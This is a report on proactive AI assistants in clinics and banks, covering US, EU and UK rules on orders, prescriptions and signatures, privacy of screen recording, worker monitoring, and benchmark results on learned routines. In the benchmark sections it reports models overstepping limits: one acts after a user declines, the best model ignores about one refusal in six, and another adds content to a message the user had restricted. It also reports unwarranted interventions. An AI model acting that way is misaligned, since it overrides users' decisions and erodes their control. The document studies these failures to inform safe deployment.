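FDA has no settled policy on agents. On August 18, 2026, it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA's paper ranks software by what it does, from giving information to acting autonomously, and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output.

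*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, gives some of FDA's examples. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks as lower risk than autonomously starting a set of orders for clot-dissolving drugs after a stroke. Advice on adjusting insulin also ranks as high risk, even though the software only supplies information. Leaving the action to a person therefore does not make a function low-risk if the person is likely to follow the advice and the advice can do serious harm. The paper also suggests testing whether agents stop at human checkpoints before irreversible actions.

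The paper says only that some agents may be devices and others may not, depending on what they do. Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn (2026), in *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, argue that regulators should not treat agents as predictive models, because agents track patients over time and carry out tasks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-part ranking, noting that the devices range from information tools for patients to systems that can initiate clinical orders. States, rather than FDA, license doctors, and some lawyers doubt that FDA has authority over software able to do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

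The FDA received hundreds of comments, Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* Draft guidance on generative AI is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. But Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away.

There are few precedents. MedTech Dive wrote in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics disagrees, pointing to UpDoc, which FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics says UpDoc uses a language model for the conversation and a fixed protocol for the medicine, under a clinician's supervision. That design would also suit an assistant, because a doctor can read a fixed protocol before anyone relies on it.

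### Orders and signatures

Hospitals that treat Medicare patients must meet federal conditions of participation. These require the practitioner who gave an order, or another who is responsible for the patient, to date, time and authenticate it promptly. Authenticating an order means confirming, usually with an electronic signature, that one takes responsibility for it. Drug orders need the signature of a practitioner whom state law and hospital policy allow to write them. The exception is flu and pneumococcal vaccines, which nurses may give under a physician-approved policy.

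An order can be signed "promptly" after someone has acted on it, as when a nurse follows a doctor's spoken order in an emergency. This does not justify having doctors sign an assistant's orders in a batch each evening. The signature on a spoken order records a decision the doctor has already made, but no doctor has made a decision when the assistant starts the order.

Standing orders come closest to a lawful way for software to start a treatment or test. These protocols let staff act when a patient meets set conditions, without waiting for an individual order. The hospital's medical staff and its nursing and pharmacy leaders must approve each protocol, which has to follow evidence-based guidelines, and the hospital must review it regularly. A practitioner still authenticates each use. A routine that an assistant has learned could go through the same process, but it would then be a written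 protocol with named people responsible for it. The rule was written with nurses and other staff in mind, so a hospital should ask its lawyers before it lets software decide that a patient meets the conditions.

The strictest signing rule applies to prescriptions for controlled substances, such as opioids and many stimulants. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) requires a practitioner who prescribes one electronically to prove their identity with two of the following: something they know, such as a password; a physical trait, such as a fingerprint; and something they have, such as a security token separate from the computer. A nurse or other agent of the practitioner may fill in the prescription, but only the practitioner may sign it.

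The signing process runs as follows:

1. The practitioner opens a list of prescriptions for a single patient, showing the drug, strength, quantity and directions.
2. The practitioner marks the ones that are ready to sign.
3. The software asks for the two factors.
4. The practitioner supplies them, and this act is the legal signature.

Practitioners cannot sign prescriptions for multiple patients at once. They may not share their password or let anyone else use their token, and those who do can lose their DEA registration. An assistant that operates the screen could technically mark prescriptions as ready on the doctor's behalf, but the clinic should prevent this because the rule requires the practitioner to do it.

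State law and hospital policy mostly determine who may enter other orders. A former Medicare incentive programme counted only orders entered by licensed professionals or credentialed medical assistants, because drug interaction warnings appear during entry and the person typing must be able to judge them. An AI assistant that fills in an order screen encounters those warnings before the doctor does, and if it dismisses one, the doctor may never learn that it appeared. The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most US hospitals, has long advised that scribes without authority to submit orders should leave them pending for someone who has it, and this advice also works well for software.

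Some actions need no signature, and delaying them can cause problems. Federal rules against "information blocking" discourage clinics and hospitals from holding back a patient's electronic records, so many release test results as soon as the laboratory finalises them. An assistant that learned to hold every result until a doctor had reviewed it could put a clinic in breach of these rules. Some states, however, restrict the immediate release of the most upsetting results. California generally requires a professional to discuss a finding of cancer with the patient before it appears online, and Texas delays certain sensitive results by about three days.

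### Certification and accreditation

Hospitals need certified electronic record software to avoid cuts to their Medicare payments. Since January 2025, a company whose certified software includes a predictive tool has had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool, including its intended use, its training data and how the developer tested its validity and fairness. Predictive tools in this sense include those that learn from data and then make recommendations.

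This rule requires disclosure but sets no minimum accuracy. It applies to tools that the health record vendor supplies, so an assistant that a hospital buys elsewhere and runs on top of the record may not be covered. In December 2025 the federal health department proposed dropping much of the required disclosure as part of a wider cut in certification requirements. A hospital that wants the information should require it in the contract rather than rely on the rule.

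In September 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance on using AI responsibly. It advises hospitals to set up governance, protect patients' data, check tools for risk and bias, monitor them after installation, train staff and report safety events confidentially. The guidance is voluntary and does not list actions that a person must approve. It is still useful to a safety officer, particularly the advice on monitoring, because a routine that works one month may fail the next if the clinic changes its forms.

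### State laws on coverage and patient messages

State laws are strictest about insurers' decisions on whether to pay for care. Since January 2025, California has let health plans use AI to review requests, but only a licensed physician or another competent professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Texas bars companies that review such requests from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review denials personally.

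All three states restrict denials but put few limits on approvals, presumably because a wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can leave the patient without treatment. An insurer's assistant may gather records and approve a scan but may not refuse one. None of these laws prohibits a clinic's assistant from requesting the scan.

Other state laws govern disclosure to patients and review of AI output. In California, when generative AI writes a message about a patient's clinical condition, the message must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it. This rule covers an assistant that texts patients about their laboratory results. Texas requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell the patient and to review the records the AI creates.

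Most states have no law about AI prescribing because their ordinary law already allows only licensed people to prescribe. Utah has made exceptions for a few companies.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

EU device law has no general exemption for advice that a doctor can check. Software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in at least class IIa, a medium-risk class, and in a higher class if an error could cause serious harm or death. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess products in class IIa or above. A warfarin tool that might qualify for leniency in the US would probably need that assessment in Europe. It would then also be a high-risk system under the AI Act, on the delayed timetable for medical devices. Software that only stores, sends or searches records usually isn't a medical device.

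Great Britain still uses older European rules, which place much medical software in the lowest class and let manufacturers declare their own compliance. NHS England said in its 2025 guidance on AI scribes that software using generative AI to summarise a consultation is likely to be a medical device. UK medicines law requires an authorised practitioner to sign a prescription, by hand or with a secure electronic signature. These rules may change, since in October 2026 British and American regulators discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

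### Should AI prescribe alone?

Zavaleta-Monestel, Castro-Gamboa and Mora-Jiménez (2026), three hospital pharmacists and researchers in Costa Rica, argue against AI prescribing alone in their editorial *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*. They accept that the technology is impressive. AMIE, a conversational medical system, beat primary care doctors on the harder questions in a test of medication knowledge. Another system, MIRA, ordered tests and prescribed drugs inside a simulated hospital record. Evaluators found three duplicate therapies and judged all three clinically reasonable. MIRA did worst at specifying the route, meaning how a patient should take a drug, such as by mouth or by injection.

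According to the editorial, neither test shows what happens in a particular hospital. A prescription can follow the guideline and still be wrong because the pharmacy has run out of the drug, the allergy list is incomplete or nobody can do the follow-up blood tests. The same caution applies to OpenAI's 99 percent safety result, which also came from simulated tasks. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues would let AI summarise medication histories and spot missing tests, but not independently start, stop or substantially change high-risk treatments. These include anticoagulants, insulin, opioids, antimicrobials, chemotherapy and any treatment involving children's doses or pregnancy. Pharmacists and prescribers would review these decisions, with enough time and the authority to refuse. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues describe this scheme as their own proposal, and nobody has yet validated it in practice.

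The warfarin refill shows a gap in that list. The doctor lowered the dose last week, so an assistant that renews the old dose reverses a clinical decision, even though the renewal does not appear to start, stop or change anything. A clinic that adopts the editorial's rule should add renewals of high-risk drugs to the list.

Utah, by contrast, can relax particular state rules for a company for a limited time while officials watch the results. A refill programme that began there early in 2026 started a national argument about whether AI should take over work that only doctors could do, according to AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The state has since added pilots for initial acne prescriptions, more refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

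*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla Health's acne service starts at $4.99 a month for patients, can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and will have physicians' review loosened in three stages. The pilot lasts one year and takes only mild-to-moderate cases, according to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients and prescribe* (2026).

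The case for such pilots is that some patients go without medicine because they cannot get or afford an appointment, so the pilots should often be compared with no care at all. Restricting which drugs and conditions they cover limits the harm from a mistake. Unlike a ban, pilots can also produce the real-world evidence that the editorial says is missing.

Utah has the stronger argument for acne creams, because a patient whose skin reacts badly can usually stop using the cream, and regulators will learn more from a year of supervised use than from another simulation. The pharmacists are right about warfarin and insulin, because a patient may feel well until they start bleeding or their blood sugar drops sharply. Utah's approach is also legally limited, since a state can waive its own licensing rules but not federal device law or the DEA's signing rule, and FDA's guidance treats software that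 advises patients as a device.

In the Utah pilots, a patient asks for a prescription and describes the problem, so neither side is really arguing about proactive assistants. A proactive assistant in a clinic may prepare a drug order without being asked, because a nurse opened a chart and the data matched a familiar pattern. Even a very good result from the Utah pilots would not show that software can identify when to act without a request.

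### What a clinician must do for six common actions

The table applies US rules. When a clinician does not need to do anything, the clinic is still responsible for sending the right information to the right place.

| Action | What a clinician must do | Law or guidance? |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a note | Nothing while it remains a draft. The clinician responsible for the care must sign the final entry | Law for hospitals, under the Medicare conditions. The Joint Commission's AI guidance is voluntary |
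| Prepare a refill | Nothing while it remains a draft. An authorised prescriber must approve it, with two-factor signing for a controlled substance | Law: state prescribing rules and the DEA's signing rule. Approved protocols and Utah's pilots allow some exceptions |
| Send a referral | Decide that the patient needs it. Other staff can usually send it | Mostly insurers' rules and clinic policy. Law for some services: Medicare requires a practitioner to certify the need for home health care |
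| File a prior authorisation | Usually nothing, unless the insurer asks for a clinician's signature or statement | Mostly insurers' rules. Law forbids knowingly false claims to federal programmes, and state AI laws restrict the insurer's denial |
| Release a test result | Usually nothing. Some states require a conversation or a delay for sensitive results | Law: federal information-blocking rules favour prompt release, and state law sets the exceptions |
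| Order a drug | Sign the order, or authenticate it promptly if staff acted on a spoken or standing order | Law: Medicare conditions for hospitals, state prescribing rules and the DEA's signing rule. FDA guidance suggests that software which chooses the drug and orders it alone is a device |

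## What the assistant may watch, keep and share

An assistant can do harm by recording a screen, even before it takes any action. In an hour, a nurse's screen may show dozens of patients' details and perhaps a message from the nurse's own doctor, and the clinic has to protect every copy the assistant makes. Five decisions control the risk. The most important is which applications and fields the assistant captures, because nobody can leak data it never recorded. The others are where it processes the images, what leaves the machine, how long the organisation keeps the data, and who may see it.

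### Choosing applications and fields

A clinic or bank should list the applications that the assistant may observe and block everything else. If it listed only forbidden applications, the assistant could observe any newly installed one until someone added it to the list. In *CAPED*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a privacy filter for phone agents that treats any screen it does not recognise as public. This default keeps the agent useful, but on a hospital computer it would expose a new messaging program as soon as someone installed it.

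Permission to observe an application should not cover every field in it. To learn the supplier payment routine, the assistant needs to record that the clerk compared the account number with the one on file and whether the two matched, but not the number itself.

Shen and colleagues built a filter that uses the user's instruction to decide what the agent may see. If someone asks the agent to send a beach photo to Bob, the filter reveals Bob's entry and that photo and masks the neighbouring chats. A proactive assistant has no such instruction, so someone has to define the purpose of its observation beforehand. A clinic could, for example, let the assistant start observing when a nurse opens the refill queue and stop when the nurse leaves it.

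### Screenshots, event logs and on-device summaries

A full screenshot preserves nearly everything the worker could see, including anything else open on the screen. A structured event log, which records clicks, key presses and the names of windows and buttons, can still reveal a lot. The recorder behind *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026) also logged web page data and the window descriptions that screen readers use, and the researchers could replay whole sessions from the log. A log like that may hold a typed password as searchable text. Leaving out the contents makes a log safer but harder to interpret. In spreadsheets, according to *The Invisible Mentor* (2025), cell contents and headers are important for working out what the user wants.

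With on-device abstraction, software on the worker's machine turns the raw capture into short descriptions and deletes the original. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes computer use at four levels, from lowest to highest: the click itself, what the click did (closed a dialog box), the method (editing a paragraph) and the goal (exporting a spreadsheet as a PDF). A higher level usually contains less personal detail, but also less of the procedure. "Paid the cleaning company's invoice" reveals little about anyone, but an assistant that learns from such summaries may never discover that the clerk checked the account number first.

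Summaries can also be wrong. The software's labels matched those of human annotators on 77 to 87 percent of actions, depending on the type of label. Once the machine has deleted the screenshots, nobody can tell which labels were wrong.

| Method | What it exposes | What the assistant loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full screenshots | Everything visible, including other patients and private messages | Little that was on the screen, but it misses phone calls |
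| Structured event log | Timing, typed text and sometimes whole pages | The meaning of an action, if the log omits field contents |
| On-device summary | Less detail, though a free-text summary may still name a patient | Small checks and conditions, and the means to verify the summary |

Summaries are the best choice for most clinics and banks, as long as a reviewer compares a sample of them with the screenshots before the machine deletes the screenshots. The reviewer must be legally allowed to see those screens.

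### What leaves the machine

If the images go to a vendor's cloud, software has to find and mask the private details first. *GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested eight models on screenshots from phones and PCs. On average, the models located 52.9 percent of private items on Android phones but only 13.5 percent on PCs, where screens are more crowded. The scoring was strict, since a model had to get both the text and its position right, and newer models probably do better. Even so, a clinic could not rely on a filter with a miss rate close to these.

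Masking text is not enough to protect private information either. Shen and colleagues planted private facts in 28 phone tasks and scored how much an observer could infer from the uploaded images. Anonymising the text lowered the score only from 0.766 to 0.752, while their own filter, which also hides pictures that the task doesn't need, lowered it to 0.268. On a broader set of 116 tasks, the filter reduced the agent's completion rate from 66.4 to 55.2 percent.

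Other designs do more of the processing on the device. *PrivacyGuard* (2026) describes one that reads the screen locally and sends only an abstract representation to the cloud. *MaskClaw* (2026) proposes a local check before a raw screenshot leaves the device. The check allows the screenshot through, masks it or asks the user.

*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, a proactive desktop assistant whose observing part runs entirely on the user's machine, using a single consumer graphics card. Ten people used Coco for a week, and the researchers collected only their approvals, rejections and direct requests for help. To help the user, however, Coco passes recent context to a second agent that does the task, so a buyer should ask where both parts run.

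### Patient information

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires clinics and hospitals to make reasonable efforts to limit patient information to the minimum necessary for the purpose. This standard does not apply when a provider requests records to treat a patient. But recording a nurse's screen to teach software a routine is an administrative purpose, so a clinic should assume that the standard applies. The nurse's right to open a record doesn't by itself justify copying it. Using a patient's entire record needs a specific justification.

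A vendor that creates, receives, stores or transmits patient information for a clinic is a "business associate," and the clinic must have a written contract with the vendor before that work begins. The contract must set out the permitted uses and require the vendor to safeguard the information, report breaches and hold subcontractors to the same restrictions. When the contract ends, the vendor must return or destroy the information if feasible. A cloud company is a business associate even if it stores only encrypted data and doesn't have the key.

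A company that only sells software and never has access to patient information does not count as a business associate. Processing images locally can therefore remove the need for a contract, but the need may return if the vendor's support staff connect to a nurse's computer to fix a fault. The clinic should also check whether the contract lets the vendor remove identifiers from patient data and use the rest to improve its own products. The vendor may not do this without such a clause.

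### Customer and market-sensitive information

US banks have a comparable duty under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which restricts sharing customers' nonpublic personal information with outside companies. A bank may share this information with a service provider under a contract that limits its use, and federal security standards require the bank to oversee that provider. With few exceptions, federal law also forbids a bank from revealing that it has filed a suspicious activity report, so an assistant should not send screens from the system where analysts write these reports to a vendor's cloud.

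Market-sensitive information can also leak inside the firm. US brokers must have policies reasonably designed to prevent the misuse of material nonpublic information, such as news of an unannounced merger. If one assistant observes both the merger team and the trading desk, it could offer a trader a spreadsheet template with the target company's name still in a column heading. This would pass information between two groups the firm keeps apart, so each group needs an assistant with a separate memory.

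### Why a log without names may still identify people

Vendors often replace employees' names with codes. Skan AI does this before any data leaves the machine, according to The Next Web's *Skan AI raises $63m to watch how office staff actually work*. The codes prevent casual snooping, but someone's pattern of work can still identify them.

In 2006, the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, replacing each user's identity with a code. Journalists identified one woman from the content of her searches, according to *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026).

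The times of someone's activity can be enough to identify them, even without any content. In *The Third-Party Access Effect*, Ito, Hsu and Ogata (2026) rounded the times in coded logs of study activity to the minute, drew a few at random from each pupil's record, and checked whether they matched any other pupil's. They concluded that the risk of identification was substantial. This kind of test may overstate the risk from strangers, who would first have to learn some of those times, but a colleague could get them from email timestamps or a shared calendar.

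In *Beyond Screen Time*, Schmitt, Gieseler and colleagues (2026) tried to match unlabelled records of phone app use to their owners, and their first guess was right 15 to 22 percent of the time. A log of key presses in an office can also reveal a disability, because someone who presses Tab six times to reach a button that colleagues click may be using a screen reader.

Under the GDPR, coded data remain personal data for an employer that can match the codes to its staff. HIPAA's simplest method of de-identification requires removing 18 kinds of identifier, including all parts of dates directly related to the patient except the year. A log entry for a prescription renewed at 9:42 on March 3 is therefore not de-identified under this method, even if it names no one.

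### How long to keep it and who may see it

Neither HIPAA nor the GDPR specifies how many days observation data may be kept, but the GDPR lets an employer keep personal data only as long as the purpose requires. In a strict 2023 decision on Amazon's warehouses, the French data protection authority (CNIL) saw no need to store 31 days of detailed data on workers when managers could consult the current day's figures, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Employee Monitoring* (2024). Amazon contested the decision.

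Deleting everything each night would make an assistant worse. When Shao and colleagues removed Coco's accumulated history, its F1 score fell from 0.48 to 0.39 with one model and by less with two others. F1 combines missed opportunities and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1. The history consisted of short text summaries, so a clinic could delete the images within days, after the sample check, and keep the summaries until someone has approved or rejected the learned routine. Records of the assistant's actions need a separate, longer retention schedule.

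Deletion should also cover what the assistant has inferred. Coco stores general conclusions about its user, and one version retrains the model on the user's feedback, which makes individual details hard to remove. Shao and colleagues recommend letting users inspect, correct and reset what the assistant has learned.

A bank or clinic should restrict access to the data its assistant collects to named reviewers with individual logins, and record each time they look. In April 2026 Meta began recording the keystrokes, clicks and mouse movements of US employees to train AI models. Paul and Singh reported for Reuters in June that Meta was pausing the programme because all its staff could reach the data, which included private conversations and performance information. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had accessed it improperly.

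### Rules on monitoring staff

The CNIL fined a French real estate company €40,000 in December 2024 for continuously filming its premises and using software that took screenshots of employees' computers every 3 to 15 minutes. The software also counted time without keyboard or mouse activity, and employees who did not make up this "inactive" time lost pay. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), the CNIL found that the screenshots had no legal basis, partly because they could capture sensitive personal information. The company had told staff about the software only orally, had not assessed the risks to them, and let several people share one administrator account.

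A bank that wants to teach an assistant may have a better argument that it needs the data than a company that wants to count working hours. But the bank would take screenshots far more often, and would still need a legal basis, a written notice, a risk assessment and individual logins. The UK regulator similarly warns that monitoring productivity through screen captures is likely to collect too much data. In Germany, a staff-elected works council generally has to agree before an employer introduces software that can monitor employees. Skan AI says the works council at Allianz in Munich gave it full approval, though The Next Web points out that this is Skan AI's own account.

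US federal law sets few limits on what employers may record on their own computers. New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring, and California gives many private-sector workers rights over their personal data.

### From helping workers to judging or replacing them

Employers have good reasons to observe work. Meta argued that "our models need real examples of how people actually use them" (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). Brokerage firms must supervise their staff, and hospitals must be able to check who opened a patient's record. Observation can also reveal a badly designed form that wastes time, although team totals are enough to show this.

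The timestamps that show the order of a nurse's steps also show how long the nurse took. A manager who can see them may start ranking nurses by speed, even if the clinic collected the timestamps to build a tool to help them. The clinic can prevent most of this by setting written limits on how the timestamps may be used and producing reports that show only team totals.

Neither measure prevents replacement, because the learned routine can be used to do the work without the worker. Skan AI's funding announcement says its observations at one bank "became the context for AI to perform that work." More than 1,800 Meta employees signed a petition against the company's programme, and some feared that the data would help build their replacements, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). The programme was still suspended in September,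 and Meta has indicated that participation would be optional if the programme returned. An employer that plans to automate a job should tell the people who do it before recording them.

Staff who expect a manager to judge the recording may follow the official procedure while being recorded and go back to their workarounds afterwards, so the assistant may not learn how they usually work. In a survey of 19 students, Ito and colleagues found that learning about the risk of being identified could make people opt out or hold back.

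### Assistants that staff bring to work

All these limits fail if an employee connects a personal assistant to a work account. *The AI Agents People Use at Home Are Showing Up at Work* (Lorica, 2026) cites figures from Jazz Security, a security vendor whose software collects data at companies. By the vendor's count, Meta's personal agent, Muse, touched corporate data at 6 percent of companies on its launch day and 39 percent within six weeks, and OpenAI's Dots reached 18 percent in two weeks. Jazz Security benefits from alarm about the problem, and its figures don't measure how much data the agents took or whether anyone was harmed.

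The risk is real even if the percentages are too high. These agents run on the vendor's computers, where the employer's security software can't monitor them, and Lorica notes that audit logs attribute their work to the employee. If a nurse connects one to a clinic account, patient information may go to a company that has no business associate contract with the clinic. HIPAA treats such a disclosure as a breach unless the clinic can show a low probability that the information was compromised, so the clinic may have to notify every affected patient.

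Some of these agents come with software the employer has already approved. OpenAI turned Dots on by default for its Enterprise customers in mid-November 2026, so administrators should check their settings before they blame staff. A ban will work better if the clinic offers an approved assistant that does the same tasks.

### What the refill assistant needs

To learn the clinic nurse's refill routine, the assistant needs to record:

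- the order in which the nurse uses the refill queue, the patient's record and the prescription form
- which items the nurse checks first, such as the current dose, the latest test and the most recent note
- the type of drug, because warfarin needs checks that a skin cream does not
- the result of each check, such as whether the blood test was recent enough
- whether the doctor signed, changed or rejected the draft
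- a temporary code that links the steps for one patient

It should never capture:

- passwords, security codes or the doctor's signing screen
- patients' names, birth dates, addresses or insurance numbers
- the text of clinical notes, or any record outside the refill queue
- private messages, the nurse's own medical record, or sound from the microphone
- the nurse's typing speed or idle time

The assistant needs more information to draft a refill than to learn the routine. It needs the patient's identity and the exact dose, and in the warfarin example the lower dose appeared only in a free-text note. A clinic could let the assistant read that patient's latest notes on the clinic's own systems and discard the text when the draft is finished. If the clinic will not allow that, the assistant should leave warfarin refills to the nurse.

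## How an assistant learns the wrong pattern

After a clinic or bank decides what its assistant may record, software has to work out which recorded steps form a routine. Mistakes here are hard to notice later because an incorrect routine runs as smoothly as a correct one.

### Extracting a routine from records

Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersonalAlign*, describe a filter that separates routines from one-off actions. They used two months of Android phone records from 91 people. Each record holds an instruction (such as checking the weather), the time, the setting and the sequence of taps. The filter works in three steps:

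1. It compares each new record with existing groups of similar records. If the wording and the taps are close enough to a group's typical record, the new one joins that group.
2. It gives each group a score, Φ(*P*) = *H* + *L* + *R*. Here *P* is the group, *H* is how stable the user's situation was, *L* reflects how many records the group holds, and *R* is how closely those records agree in wording and execution.
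3. If the score passes a set boundary, the group becomes a routine. The assistant then receives the typical instruction with its most common time and setting.

The stability term *H* comes from entropy, a measure of spread. For times of day, the normalised entropy is −Σ *p* log₂ *p* / log₂ 24, where *p* is the share of records in each hour. It is 0 if a clerk always pays an invoice in the same hour and 1 if the payments are spread evenly over the day. Lower entropy means a more stable situation and a stronger case for a routine.

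The cleaning company's eleven invoices would score high on all three terms, since the clerk paid them at about the same time each month with the same clicks. But the clerk paid them because the account number matched the one on file, and no term measures that. Because the formula adds the terms, many repetitions can also make up for an unstable situation.

The test of the filter used 215 hand-checked routines and 100 moments when the user needed no help. Working from recent records alone, GPT-5.1 made a suggestion in 62 of those 100 moments. With the filter, it made one in 49. Four other models, without the filter, made suggestions in 94 to 98 of them. A fifth, GUI-Owl, did so in only 31, but it recognised just 57 percent of the moments when the user needed help.

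The filter helps, but the assistant still interrupts about half the time when it should be quiet. Most of the routines were harmless, such as signing in to an app or setting an alarm, and some people had no clear routine.

### What the 2026 tests found

*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on a simulated Android phone with 23 apps. The test had four invented users: a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother. The model could read a log of the user's past behaviour but not the profile behind it. In 64 proactive tasks it got no instruction, only the time, the place and the state of the phone, and had to act, ask or stay silent. Another model played the user and could refuse an offer. Each situation came up for all four users, but the right response could differ. When the user arrived at the office, for example, the model might need to order coffee for one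 user and do nothing for another.

The researchers then sorted the failures of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model overall, into four classes:

| Failure | What happened | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Unwarranted intervention | The model acted when it had no good reason to | 60% |
| False passivity | The model did nothing when help was due | 20% |
| Navigation failure | The model got lost in the app | 15% |
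| Acting after a refusal | The user declined and the model went ahead | 5% |

These shares come from only 20 failed tasks, so "5 percent" is a single case. A separate measure of how often models stopped after a refusal is more worrying. Even the best performer, the open model Qwen3.5-122B, stopped only 83 percent of the time. It therefore ignored about one refusal in six, which would be unacceptable for someone handling payments.

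Clutter, such as idle scrolling and unrelated browsing, is one cause of unwarranted intervention. Chai and colleagues tested models on screen recordings with and without it. Without the clutter, 92 percent of GPT-5.2's suggestions were correct, compared with 51 percent with it. The model found about 84 percent of the real tasks either way, so the clutter mainly led it to propose tasks that did not exist. In recordings with no task at all, the scoring formula implies that even the most restrained model, Seed-1.8, proposed about 1.7 tasks per recording, compared with 0.04 for people.

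In *Act2Intention*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether a system could divide a stream of taps into separate tasks, describe each one, predict the next task and carry it out. Their dataset covers 72,511 intentions in 52 phone apps. Software generated most of the intentions, but the tests used only records from real people.

After training, two small models divided the stream perfectly, but their descriptions scored only about 0.5 for similarity to the right answer, where 1 is a perfect match, mostly because they were too general or left out details. In a clinic, "renewed the patient's warfarin" would fairly describe what the nurse did but omit the dose.

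The best complete system finished the right task 23 percent of the time. When the researchers told it what the user wanted, it succeeded 48 percent of the time, so wrong guesses and poor execution both caused many failures. The test did not cover when to offer help.

The week-long desktop trial of Coco is useful because office computers are more complex than phones. Shao and colleagues had Coco learn from users' approvals and dismissals. Coco also searched its own records for times when it had stayed silent while the user repeated an operation, and treated these as missed chances to help. The researchers acknowledge that such repetition may indicate an opportunity to help but doesn't confirm that the user wanted it.

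Coco's average F1 score rose from 0.20 to 0.52 over the week. In a separate test on synthetic data, the same kind of learning raised the false-alarm rate of Coco's underlying model from 5 to 25 percent, largely because the untrained model hardly ever offered help. By the second day, one researcher's copy had learned to treat a visible "TODO" as a cue to help, and by the fifth it had learned to stay quiet if the user was only scrolling past one. When the user is working on a research draft, a crude rule leads to a few dismissed pop-ups.

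### Newer models

Most of these tests used models that have since been replaced. The commercial models in Act2Intention, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were already old when it appeared. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones in October, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Twenty trained annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models in simulated email, calendar, chat and wallet apps.

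| Test | Main models | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Chai and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5-Plus, Seed-1.8 | 28 points out of 100, against 90 for people |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Seed 2.0 Pro and eight open models | 44 of 64 proactive tasks |
| Yan and colleagues | Small open models trained for the test; GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro in some stages | 23% of tasks completed |
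| Shao and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | F1 of 0.52 after a week |
| Pei and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7, GPT-5.6 Luna and six others | 73% of responses acceptable |

The scores in different rows measure different things, so comparing them cannot show progress. Within HALO, however, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 73 percent and the older Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 56 percent, mainly because the newer model more often took no action. It did so in 30 percent of cases, against 4 percent for the older model.

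Too much initiative is still the main fault. Across all ten models, 61 percent of rejected responses came too early or went too far. Annotators accepted an average of 55 percent of responses about finance and 53 percent of those about health, though these scenarios concerned household money and personal wellbeing rather than banks and hospitals.

Reading the relevant records first seems to help. Annotators accepted 59 percent of reminders when the model had opened a useful file or database entry, and 41 percent when it hadn't. The gap shrinks to about 9 points among responses to the same situation.

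A model can read a rule and still break it. In one scenario, the user had authorised a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers." Claude Opus 5.5 found that restriction, then sent a message that added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning.

None of these tests includes GPT-6 Astra, the model that produced OpenAI's 99 percent result on clinical tasks. It may well do better than the models tested. But the tests measure single decisions, so a model could pass all of them and still have learned a routine that is wrong for the bank or clinic.

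### A coincidence taken for a rule

Suppose a clinic sees its diabetic patients on Tuesdays, and a doctor orders the same blood test for nearly all of them. An assistant could learn that the test goes with diabetes or that it goes with Tuesdays, and the records support both equally well. If the clinic later moves its diabetic patients to Wednesdays, an assistant that learned "Tuesday" will draft orders for the test for whoever comes in on Tuesday. The filter that Lyu and colleagues describe is vulnerable to this error because it rewards a regular time and setting.

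A bank clerk may release some invoices without a phone call because they come from long-standing suppliers whose accounts have not changed. If all of those invoices happen to be under $2,000, the assistant may learn to skip the call for any invoice under that amount. It would then skip the call for a fraudster's $1,900 invoice, even though the account number is new.

Because watching more Tuesdays will not show which rule is right, the assistant needs a case where the two rules predict different things, such as a diabetic patient who comes in on a Friday.

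### A missing exception

A clerk normally pays a software supplier on the due date but withholds payment while the bank disputes a bill. If no dispute arose while the assistant was watching, the routine it learned has no step for one. Likewise, a nurse may prepare dozens of renewals for lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug. Patients should normally stop taking it if they become pregnant, but the recorded cases may not include a pregnant patient.

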